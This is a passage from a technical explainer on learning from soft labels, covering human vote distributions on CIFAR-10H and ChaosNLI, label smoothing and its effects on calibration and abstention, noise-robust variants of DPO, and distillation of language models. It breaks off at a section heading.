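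On other CIFAR-10 photographs, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On photographs of related but different things, such as a zebra for the category "horse", it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy improved much more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the photographs of related things. Both improvements were larger on photographs further from the training data. Networks trained on votes were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

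Peterson and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs that an algorithm had altered slightly to mislead them. Under a simple attack, training on votes roughly halved the cross-entropy and raised accuracy for five of the eight architectures. Under a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 1% with votes and 0% with ordinary labels, so training on votes didn't make the networks robust in practice.

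*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that some reported accuracy gains from soft labels may simply come from better majority labels, since collecting 50 new votes per image also corrects mistakes in the old labels. Peterson and colleagues' comparison is open to this objection because their hard labels were the original ones, not the majority of the new votes. The 2026 study also found that models trained on human vote distributions matched people's uncertainty better than models trained on hard labels or artificially generated soft labels.

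Recent studies that derive majority votes and vote distributions from the same annotations find that models trained on them differ little in accuracy but a lot in their predicted probabilities. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report accuracies on CIFAR-10H of 85.7% with majority votes and 86.9% with vote distributions, which varied by about one point between runs. Training on vote distributions reduced the divergence from the human votes, KL(p‖q), by 38%, from 0.575 to 0.356. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* reports an average reduction of 32% over three datasets of images and text, with accuracy at least as good on each.

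Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, obtained similar results with language models on ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 76.9% with majority labels and 77.8% with vote distributions, a difference that could easily be chance, but the divergence fell by 40%, from 0.226 to 0.136. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement across items rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Rescaling the majority-trained model's confidence by a single constant left this correlation at 0.49, so the model was not only overconfident but had also learned less about which items divide people.

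Kohli repeated the training with fewer votes per pair:

| Labels | Divergence from human votes | Correlation with human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 100 votes | 0.232 | 0.48 |
| Distribution of 3 votes | 0.154 | 0.57 |
| Distribution of 10 votes | 0.144 | 0.61 |
| Distribution of 20 votes | 0.140 | 0.63 |
| Distribution of 100 votes | 0.135 | 0.65 |

Three votes kept as a distribution were better by both measures than a hundred votes reduced to their majority. The three-vote result is slightly too favorable, because the choice of when to stop training relied on held-out pairs with all 100 votes, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. On 990 conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, distributions of three votes reduced the divergence from 0.323 to 0.082, and using all 58 votes reduced it only a little further, to 0.054.

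The correlation needs more votes than the divergence does. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) explains why in another setting. The share of m votes is an unbiased label for any m, including m = 1, but a nonlinear function of that share is generally biased. Entropy, the usual measure of disagreement, is nonlinear. For a pair with a true probability of 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits, but the entropy of three votes averages only 0.58 bits, because all three people agree 37% of the time and the measured entropy is then zero.

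Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this bias doesn't affect training on vote shares. It does affect a developer who uses a few votes per item to filter out controversial items or give them less weight. Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The model trained on those votes achieved a higher correlation on new pairs, presumably because it could average over similar items.

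### More items or more votes per item

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 votes and has plenty of unlabeled items. If the model is correct and trains on every vote, the 1/(nm) rate depends only on the total number of votes. Ten thousand items with one vote each therefore give the same precision as a thousand items with ten votes each, as long as a thousand is still much larger than the number of weights.

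For majority votes, the variance is 1/(n√m), which equals √m divided by the total number of votes. For the same total, ten votes per item therefore give about 3.2 times the variance of one vote per item. More items are also better if the developer trains on every vote but the curve is wrong, because the mismatch term shrinks only as the number of items, n, grows. Under the theory of Cheng and colleagues, repeated votes are therefore never better than new items if new items are free.

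New items often cost money too, though. If an item costs as much as c votes, minimizing (a + b/m)/n for a fixed budget gives m = √(bc/a). With a mismatch term one-tenth of the sampling term, the best number is about three votes per item if an item costs the same as a vote, and ten if it costs ten times as much. Medical scans are expensive, so several readings of each are easy to justify. Generating another pair of responses from a language model is cheap compared with paying someone to read them, so for preference data the formula gives many comparisons with few votes each.

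This analysis assumes a simple model fitted to a large dataset. A large network that trains on the same data many times can memorize single labels, which is a reason to collect more votes per item. Developers also need repeated votes on at least some items to estimate annotators' reliability or check calibration. Kohli varied the votes but kept the items fixed, and considers how best to split a budget between items and votes an open question.

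A developer can also collect more votes for some items than for others. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of their images accounted for most of the human uncertainty, and suggested concentrating on those. But a rule for choosing which items get more votes can bias the labels. Suppose a developer collects three votes per item and adds seven more only if the three disagree. If the true probability of a vote for A is 0.7, the average vote share for A is then 0.76, because collection stops after three votes for A 34% of the time, giving a label of 1, but stops after three votes for B only 3% of the time, giving a label of 0.

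Training on every vote separately removes this bias. The item then counts ten times if it has ten votes and three times if it has three, and under this weighting 70% of all votes are for A on average. Weighting each vote share by its number of votes has the same effect.

### The same votes, one at a time

When every item has the same number of votes, a developer can train the network on the vote shares in every pass through the data, or on a single vote per item, drawn anew each pass. The expected loss is the same, and single votes only add sampling noise to the gradient. Peterson and colleagues compared the two in 2019, starting from pretrained networks. Cross-entropy on held-out human votes was nearly the same either way (0.32 and 0.31 for one architecture, 0.28 and 0.28 for another). On newly collected photographs, the drawn labels sometimes did better, and the largest clear difference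 was 0.42 with drawn labels against 0.49 with vote shares.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh made the comparison more systematically, training an 18-layer network from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and testing it on the other 2,000. They compared vote shares with two ways of using single votes. In one, they drew a fresh label from the shares on every pass. In the other, they rotated through the actual votes in a fixed order, so that each vote appeared once before any repeated. They measured the soft negative log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy against the full human vote distribution:

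| Votes per image | Vote shares | Fresh draws | Rotation through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All (about 51) | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With all the votes, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Accuracy was 87.0% with fresh draws and 86.9% with vote shares, and the calibration errors were also almost equal. Over 200 training passes, the model trained on fresh draws got close to its final loss about 36 passes earlier. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the vote distribution of another image, accuracy fell to 12% and the loss was 2.30, the same as if the model had given all ten categories equal probability. The benefit of drawn labels therefore depends on pairing each image with its own votes, and doesn't come from the noise alone.

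With fewer votes, training on single votes did better in every comparison. A plausible explanation is that five votes often give the wrong share, such as 0.8 or 1 when the true share is 0.7. Both methods train the network toward the same wrong share, but with single votes the labels keep changing, which makes it harder to fit that share exactly on each image. The network then relies more on what similar images have in common.

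The evidence for this explanation is weak. If sparse votes were the cause, the advantage of fresh draws should nearly vanish at 50 votes, where the shares are almost the same as the full distributions. Instead, it was larger at 50 votes (0.034) than at 5 (0.026), and fell to 0.004 with all 51. The loss was also higher with 50 votes than with 25 under all three methods, which suggests considerable noise in the experiment. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did find larger improvements on images whose sampled votes were further from the full distribution, but the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.16.

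The study ran each sparse setting only five times. With five runs, its statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.031 even if all five agree, so none of the twelve comparisons could remain significant after correction. The study is a workshop paper on one dataset with one architecture, and its sparse votes were random subsets of a dense collection. In real datasets with few votes, the annotators may differ more from one item to the next. All twelve results point in the same direction, which is a reason to try single votes when votes are few, but this doesn't establish that single votes work better.

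The harm from keeping a drawn label fixed for many passes is much clearer, since every slower schedule did worse than fresh draws in all five runs. The slowest schedule, which used four draws per image one after the other, ended at a loss of 0.669, compared with 0.503 for fresh draws. Rotating through five votes and changing the vote on every pass gave 0.565. Four draws and five votes carry a similar amount of information, so most of the damage probably came from training on one label long enough to memorize it. A developer with a handful of votes per item can avoid this just by alternating between them.

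### Flat and sharp minima

Networks trained on fresh draws ended up in flatter regions of the loss than networks trained on vote shares. Near a minimum, moving the parameters a small distance δ in the direction of largest curvature, λ, raises the loss by about λδ²/2. With the values that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured, a move of length 0.05 would raise the loss by about 0.13 after training on fresh draws (λ = 105) and 0.30 after training on vote shares (λ = 242). The sum of the curvatures over all directions differed even more, at 1,634 for fresh draws and 4,946 for vote shares. The largest curvature was also lower for fresh draws at every number of votes per image.

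Gradient noise from sampled labels may explain the flatness. The noise keeps moving the parameters, and each move raises the loss more in a narrow valley, so training is less likely to stay there. Rotating through the votes in a fixed order gave the same flatness as drawing them at random, so the effect seems to require only that each step use a single vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh observed this link between single votes and flatness but didn't derive it.

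Many researchers expect flat minima to generalize better, because the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly at a flat minimum. These experiments give that idea little support. With full vote distributions, the flatter networks were no better on held-out images. The flattest networks, with a λ of 18, were trained on mismatched votes and were useless. Curvature is also an unreliable measure in networks like this one, which normalize the output of each layer, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant can change the curvature without changing any prediction.

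Flatness could still matter on unfamiliar inputs, where the population loss doesn't constrain the model. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the networks' uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of images. Their score was the probability that a network is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, one standard uncertainty measure scored 0.863 for vote shares, 0.879 for fresh draws and 0.886 for rotation. Single votes did better than vote shares on five of six measures, but the scores for vote shares varied by about 0.04 between runs, which is more than the differences between methods.

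With CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show other categories, fresh draws did better on all six measures. Each gain was less than 0.01, and two had p-values below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. So single votes made the networks at most slightly better at recognizing that an image is unfamiliar. The test didn't measure which answers the networks give on such images.

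## Plain labels and smoothed labels

Vote distributions are expensive, because several people have to label each item. Label smoothing turns a hard label into a soft one at no cost. The developer chooses a number e, often 0.1, takes that share of the probability away from the labeled class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

t′ₖ = (1 − e)tₖ + e/K.

With e = 0.1 and four classes, the hard label "cat" becomes 0.925 for cat and 0.025 each for fox, dog and rabbit. These extra probabilities contain no information about the picture, since a cat that looks like a fox gets the same smoothed label as any other cat.

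### An optimum with the same top answer

Cross-entropy depends only on the average label, so the population optimum with smoothed labels is their average, (1 − e)p + e/K. For the cat that looks somewhat like a fox, smoothing changes the optimal probabilities from 0.72, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.02 to 0.673, 0.205, 0.079 and 0.043. The order of the classes stays the same, but a perfectly fitted model would be underconfident in the top class, giving it 67% instead of the true 72%.

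A developer who knows e can undo the smoothing by subtracting e/K from each probability and dividing the result by 1 − e. Smoothing therefore neither helps nor hurts when data is unlimited and the model is flexible. The reasons to use or avoid it come from limited data and imperfect models.

### Bounded scores and tight clusters

With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the score of the labeled class exceeds each of the others by log(1 + K(1 − e)/e), which is 3.6 for K = 4 classes and smoothing e = 0.1. The loss rises if the gap grows further, whereas with a hard label it keeps falling. A network that memorizes smoothed training labels therefore gives the labeled class a probability of 92.5% instead of nearly 100%.

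Smoothing also multiplies the label variance by (1 − e)², or 0.81 here. It shrinks the differences between the classes' average labels too, so the lower variance alone doesn't make the labels more informative. Smoothing can still reduce the error by pulling estimates toward equal probabilities, as long as the sampling noise this removes outweighs the bias it adds. Suppose there are two classes, and a developer estimates the probability of one of them by averaging labels. If the true probability is 0.7, smoothing with e = 0.1 adds a bias of 0.02, and the smoothed average is more accurate than the plain average for up to 99 labels. If the true probability is 0.99, the bias is 0.049, and the smoothed average is less accurate for any number of labels.

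*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) showed how smoothing changes a network's internal representations. The last layer compares an image's representation with a template for each class. Training with smoothed labels favors representations that are close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others. In plots of three classes at a time, the representations formed broad clusters with plain labels and tight clusters at the corners of a triangle with smoothed labels. Accuracy hardly changed with smoothing, going from 72.1% to 72.7% on the 100-category CIFAR-100 and staying at 80.9% on the larger ImageNet.

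Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyze a linear classifier for which this clustering improves accuracy. One input feature determines the class and all the others are noise. With fewer than about two examples per feature, many weightings separate the training examples perfectly. Training on plain labels produces the one with the widest margin, which relies partly on the noise. Smoothing gives every example the same target score, and weights that use only the informative feature reach that target for all examples. Once there are more examples than features, no other weights can. With 1,000 features, smoothing therefore reduces the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy from about 2,000 to just over 1,000.

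Any positive amount of smoothing has this effect, although training takes much longer if the amount is small. The result assumes the informative feature has no noise. When that feature is noisy, Beck and colleagues find that smoothing helps only if the other features vary enough. They also trained a linear classifier to tell planes from cats using features from a pretrained network, and used a related penalty on the scores instead of smoothing. Accuracy jumped when they introduced the penalty and then barely depended on its strength, as their theory predicts.

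### Better calibration, worse teachers

Müller and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a trained model's scores by one constant:

| Task | Plain labels | Plain labels with temperature scaling | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
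| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English-German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

These improvements are possible even though the population optimum is miscalibrated, because networks trained on limited data with hard labels are usually overconfident and smoothing biases them in the opposite direction. The two errors partly cancel, so smoothing improves calibration only when the network would otherwise be overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) derives the same optimum for language models and also recommends smoothing as a remedy for overconfidence. Temperature scaling did at least as well on all three tasks, and it doesn't alter the training.

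Translation models trained with smoothed labels produced better translations than those trained with plain labels, but had worse cross-entropy on held-out text. No temperature removed either difference, so calibration explains only part of what smoothing does.

Smoothing also made networks worse teachers in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. On handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with plain labels and dropout (which randomly switches off neurons). Its error rate was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The teachers differed in both smoothing and dropout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, varied only the smoothing. The smoothed teachers were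 more accurate, but their students did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly on smoothed labels.

This problem does not arise at the population optimum, which preserves every difference between the true probabilities. A perfectly fitted teacher would still show that one cat looks more like a fox than another does. But a real teacher fits one label per training image, and smoothing assigns all cats the same small probability for fox. Müller and colleagues estimated how much information the difference between two classes' scores gave about which training image the network had seen. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate was little more than one bit, about enough to tell which of the two classes the image belonged to.

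*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirms that smoothing makes the clusters too tight and adds that it makes networks overconfident on the inputs they misclassify. This overconfidence matters for any system that uses a model's confidence to decide when to trust it.

### Abstaining and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can abstain when its highest probability falls below a threshold, and leave those cases to a person. How well this works depends only on how the classifier ranks inputs by confidence. With unlimited data, smoothing transforms every highest probability by the same increasing function, so it can't change that ranking. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing does change the ranking in practice. They trained several architectures to classify ImageNet photographs and to label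 the pixels of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. More smoothing consistently made abstention work worse, even where it raised accuracy. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet photographs to at most 1%, the smoothed models had to reject nearly all the photographs.

The reason is visible in the loss. With scores sₖ and labeled class y, smoothing adds

e(s_y − average score)

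to the plain loss. This penalty lowers the score of the labeled class. If the network's top choice is usually correct, the top choice and the label coincide and the penalty restrains the network's confidence. If the top choice is usually wrong, the penalty mostly falls on another class. Xia and colleagues show that the average downward push on the top score is e times the difference between the true probability of that class and 1/K. With 1,000 classes and e = 0.1, a prediction that is right 95% of the time gets a push of 0.095, and one that is right 30% of the time gets a push of only 0.030. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most where confidence is justified.

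To see what happens on inputs that the models fit less well, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same categories. They then accepted the 10% of images on which each model was most confident:

| Smoothing e | Photographs accepted | Errors on them | Sketches accepted | Errors on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
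| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

With e = 0.1, the accepted images contained 470 errors, compared with 168 without smoothing, and most of the additional errors were on sketches. This is strong evidence that smoothing can increase errors in a system that relies on confidence, even if plain and smoothed labels lead to the same top answer with unlimited data.

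Much of the damage is reversible. Smoothed models tend to have higher raw scores on wrong answers than on right ones with the same probability. Xia and colleagues therefore divided the top score by the overall size of the score vector and ranked inputs by the result. This restored most of the lost performance for smoothed models but did little for models trained on plain labels.

Smoothing can also make it harder to recognize inputs that belong to none of the known classes. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that every amount of smoothing made this recognition worse, and larger amounts made it worse still, while accuracy and calibration improved. One explanation it offers is that smoothing trains the network to be slightly uncertain about familiar images, which is how it should respond to unfamiliar ones. Using the same amount of smoothing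 for every example may be the problem, and *SmoothOperator* (2026) proposes adjusting the amount for each example to improve recognition of unknown classes.

### Smoothing when some labels are wrong

Several researchers have recommended smoothing for datasets with wrong labels. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) cites earlier findings that it helps about as much as methods that explicitly correct the loss for errors. In *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021) give a theoretical reason by proving that losses that penalize confident predictions, as smoothing does, become symmetric as the penalty grows without limit. A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to a constant, and evenly spread random errors don't move the optimum of such a loss. But this protection is complete only for an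 infinitely strong penalty, which would force the model to give every class the same probability.

Random errors already act like smoothing. If a share f of labels between two classes flips at random, a true probability p becomes (1 − 2f)p + f in the data, exactly as if someone had smoothed the labels with e = 2f. Smoothing such labels again moves the optimum further from the truth. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, conclude that the smoothing rate should fall as errors become more common. If r* is the best rate for clean labels, the best rate for flipped ones is

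(r* − 2f)/(1 − 2f).

With r* = 0.3 and 10% flips, this is 0.125. With r* = 0 it is −0.25, and a negative rate gives the labeled class a target above 1 and the other class a target below 0. In their experiments on small datasets, the best rate was positive when errors were rare and negative when they were common. Smoothing can therefore help with noisy labels because it reduces overfitting, but it doesn't correct the errors.

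### Conservative and robust DPO

Developers face the same choice with human preferences, since annotators sometimes click on the wrong response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to comparisons with a cross-entropy loss. Let L(A over B) be that loss when the label favors A. For a reported preference for A and an assumed flip rate f, two variants of DPO use these losses:

- Conservative DPO: (1 − f) L(A over B) + f L(B over A)
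- Robust DPO: [(1 − f) L(A over B) − f L(B over A)]/(1 − 2f).

Conservative DPO is label smoothing with e = 2f. It replaces the label 1 with 1 − f. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes using this target as training toward a fixed distance from the starting model. With f = 0.1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the robust version and proved that its average over the random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. The robust loss amounts to negative smoothing, with labels of 1.125 and −0.125 when f = 0.1. The names are easy to confuse, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents the conservative loss, with its plus sign, as robust DPO.

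Suppose everyone truly prefers A, but 10% of the labels flip at random. The three methods then train on these labels:

| Method | Label if the report is right | Label if it is flipped | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.058 |
| Robust DPO | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.00 | 0.141 |

Conservative DPO has the lowest variance and the largest bias. Robust DPO has no bias, but its labels are 1.25 times as spread out as plain ones, which multiplies the variance by 1.56. Wei and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between training loss and population loss, and one term in it also scales with the spread of the labels, by 0.8 for conservative DPO's smoothed labels and 1.25 for robust DPO's corrected ones.

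A fixed flip rate can change a reward model's ranking even though it doesn't change the preferred response in any pair that people compare. Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B, C and D are 5, 4, 2 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the gap of 5 between A and D shrinks to 2.14, while each gap of 2 shrinks only to 1.42. Even with unlimited data, plain training would place A 2.14 above D and B 2.83 above D, ranking B above A. Conservative DPO's labels would compress large gaps even more. The robust correction would recover the true gaps.

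### When the biased labels win

For a single pair with n labels, the expected squared error of the average label is the squared bias plus the variance divided by n. If A is certainly better, this gives

- 0.010 + 0.090/n for plain labels
- 0.032 + 0.058/n for smoothed labels
- 0.141/n for corrected labels.

Smoothed labels are best with one label, plain labels with two to five, and corrected labels with six or more. When the true probability is closer to one half, the biased schemes remain best up to larger numbers of labels. With a true probability of 0.7, smoothed labels are best with up to 22 labels, plain labels with 23 to 78, and corrected labels with 79 or more. This is because flips distort probabilities near one half less, so there is less bias to remove, and because the labels are noisier even without flips.

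A model learns from similar pairs together, so a real dataset may be well past these thresholds even with one label per pair. The calculation applies more directly to unusual prompts that share little with the rest of the data.

All three methods produce the same winner from the same votes, because each method's average label is 0.5 plus a positive multiple of the vote margin. If A wins six of ten votes, the averages are 0.6, 0.58 and 0.625. So for a single pair, the correction changes only how strongly the model favors A.

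*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a simulation that shows the same pattern for a linear model. With 10% to 40% random flips, robust DPO reduced the average relative error of the fitted weights from 0.632 to 0.406. The correction brought the weights closer to the right length but left their direction unchanged, at an angle of 0.383 from the true weights.

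The correction also carries a risk for flexible models. Once a model has memorized a pair, it predicts the reported winner with probability close to 1. The gradient of plain DPO then vanishes, and conservative DPO pulls the prediction back toward 0.9. Robust DPO keeps pushing toward the reported winner with a strength of at least f/(1 − 2f), or 0.125, because its label is greater than 1. For a pair with a single label, the loss has no minimum. The lack of bias therefore helps only if correct and flipped labels on similar pairs can offset each other before the model memorizes them. Wei and colleagues found that negative smoothing works better after a period of ordinary training, which lets the network learn the clean patterns first.

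Another way to correct for flips avoids such extreme labels. If q is the model's probability for the reported winner, the developer can minimize −log[(1 − f)q + f(1 − q)], the log loss on the reported label, which may be flipped. This is a biased estimate of the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but its population optimum is still the true probability, and the loss on a single flipped label can't exceed −log f, or 2.3. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, this approach had a slightly lower error than robust DPO (0.385 against 0.406). *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) also found that correcting the predictions worked better than correcting the loss in image and text classification.

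### Tests with flipped preferences

Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched training on clean labels. When they instead trained a reward model and then optimized the policy against it, the plain version scored 0.78, the conservative version 0.87 and the robust version 0.94, so smoothing helped here, though it had not helped with DPO. According to their theory, if a fraction f of the labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as much data as plain DPO on clean labels, or 1.6 times as much at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%. The task was easy enough that 10,000 comparisons sufficed, partly because Chowdhury and colleagues had removed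 pairs that were nearly tied.

They also tested the methods on real dialogue preferences with an unknown flip rate. Robust DPO improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model by 51%, plain DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. This comparison favors robust DPO because they set f to 0.1 for both variants after finding that robust DPO worked best with that value.

Luo and colleagues ran a more recent test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons. They flipped a known share of the labels, gave both variants the true rate, and had a separate reward model compare the responses with those of plain DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The table shows how often the judge preferred each method, averaged over three runs:

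| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Conservative DPO was the worst at every flip rate, as expected if bias matters more than variance at this amount of data. These results come from two passes through the data. After one pass, the three methods had almost equal win rates, between 29.3% and 30.4%. At the start of training, when the model gives both responses a probability of 0.5, the three gradients differ only by a constant factor, so the methods can diverge only after its predictions move away from 0.5.

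Robust DPO depends on knowing the flip rate. If a developer assumes 10% flips and there are none, the correction turns a true probability of 0.7 into 0.75, and the loss has no minimum for any pair with a true probability above 0.9. A developer can easily assume too many flips by mistaking honest disagreement for error. In the simulation with clean labels, Luo and colleagues measured an error of 0.445 for robust DPO and 0.162 for plain DPO.

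The flip rate can also vary from pair to pair. When flips in the simulation depended on an irrelevant feature of the input, they shifted the fitted weights in the wrong direction, and robust DPO did not correct the shift (the angle was 0.591 without robust DPO and 0.592 with it). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) handles this variation by estimating a flip probability for each pair, ignoring pairs where it is 50% and reversing the label where it is higher. Luo and colleagues also give each comparison its own weight, and their method's win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at all three flip rates. The win rate was 52.8% without any added flips, so part of the advantage came from something other than repairing added flips.

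No method can reliably identify a wrong label when the two options have similar rewards. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true reward gap, and considers a flip as likely as a correct report, would have a 1/(1 + e^|gap|) chance of misjudging whether a single label was flipped, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.7, that chance is 30%.

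## A teacher model's full probabilities and its sampled answers

Label smoothing gives every picture of a cat the same target probabilities, but a model that has already learned the task can give each picture its own. In distillation, developers use such a model as a teacher, usually to train a smaller student that is cheaper to run. When both are language models, a developer can train the student on text the teacher wrote, on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word at each point in that text, or on the teacher's evaluation of text the student wrote. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student would learn to write exactly like the teacher from any of the three.

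### Three losses with one optimum

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each step it reads the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the text so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let p be the teacher's list of probabilities after some prefix, and q the student's. The three losses at that prefix are

- Sampled text: −log q(a), where a is the token that the teacher drew from p
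- Full probabilities: KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))
- Judgment of the student's text: KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)).

The prefixes come from the teacher's text for the first two losses and from the student's text for the third.

A token sampled from the teacher is an unbiased hard label for p, so the first two losses differ on average only by the teacher's entropy and are both minimized at q = p. The third loss is zero at q = p, and any student with zero loss must generate text with the same probabilities as the teacher. Such a student must match the teacher's probabilities for the first token, so it reaches the same second steps as the teacher, where it must match them again, and so on through the text.

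Developers call the third method *on-policy distillation* because the text comes from the policy they are training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and the token's reward is log p(a) − log q(a). Each reward affects only its own token, even though that token also helps determine which prefixes come next. Ignoring this later effect can change the optimum, but only if the student can't match the teacher.

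### How much sampling costs

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, derive the best possible error rates for a student that is simply a table, with a separate row of probabilities for each context. With S contexts, A possible tokens and n samples, the rates are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| What the teacher provides | Error | With S = 100, A = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 |
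|---|---|---|
| The sampled token | √(SA/n) | 0.32 |
| The sampled token and its probability | SA/n | 0.1 |
| The probabilities of all tokens | S/n | 0.0001 |

A student given the teacher's full probabilities learns them exactly for each context after seeing it once, so its only remaining error comes from contexts that never appeared. Its advantage over a student given sampled answers is much larger here than it would be for real students, because a neural network learns about one context from others like it. The advantage also shrinks if the teacher is nearly certain of every token, since its samples then hardly vary.

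The middle row describes an early programming interface to OpenAI's GPT-3, which returned the probability of each token it wrote. A developer might multiply each token's loss by its reported probability. Zhao and Zhu prove that the student would then learn the wrong probabilities even from unlimited data. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first appears 70% of the time and each appearance is weighted by 0.7, so its total weight is 0.49, compared with 0.09 for the second. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities the student learns, 0.84 and 0.16. A different loss, based on squared errors, removes the bias and reaches the rate in the table.

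### Students that cannot match the teacher

Suppose a sentence has two good continuations, to which the teacher p gives 49.5% each, and a bad one, to which it gives 1%. A very limited student q can either give a third to each continuation or give 98% to one of the good ones and 1% to each of the others. KL(p‖q) is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the single choice, because it is large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher often writes. KL(q‖p) is 0.91 for the even spread and 0.63 for the single choice, because it is large when the student often writes something to which the teacher gives little probability. Even with unlimited data, minimizing KL(p‖q) therefore selects the even spread, while minimizing KL(q‖p) selects the single choice. The even spread produces more variety, but a third of its continuations are bad.

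A student trained on the teacher's text also has to continue its own text later. If it has a 1% chance at each step of writing something the teacher never would, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. After that, its training gives it little guidance on how to continue. The resulting loss of quality is called *exposure bias*. In distillation, researchers measure it as the average of KL(p‖q) on the student's prefixes minus the average on the teacher's prefixes.

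Exposure bias need not be inherent to learning from text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) states that if the student's model class contains the teacher, more data improves the generated text at a rate that doesn't depend on its length; otherwise, quality can get worse as texts get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the errors seen in practice come from the architecture, the data or the optimization.

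A student can also do poorly on long texts without a mismatch between the prefixes it sees in training and those it produces itself. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which some student in the class has an error that shrinks as texts get longer, but training on the teacher's text selects another whose error doesn't shrink. The log loss in one rare context adds up over a long text until it outweighs everything else. Training on the student's own text would remove a mismatch in prefixes, but a poor result on long texts doesn't prove that the mismatch caused it.

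### Mixing sampled tokens with full probabilities

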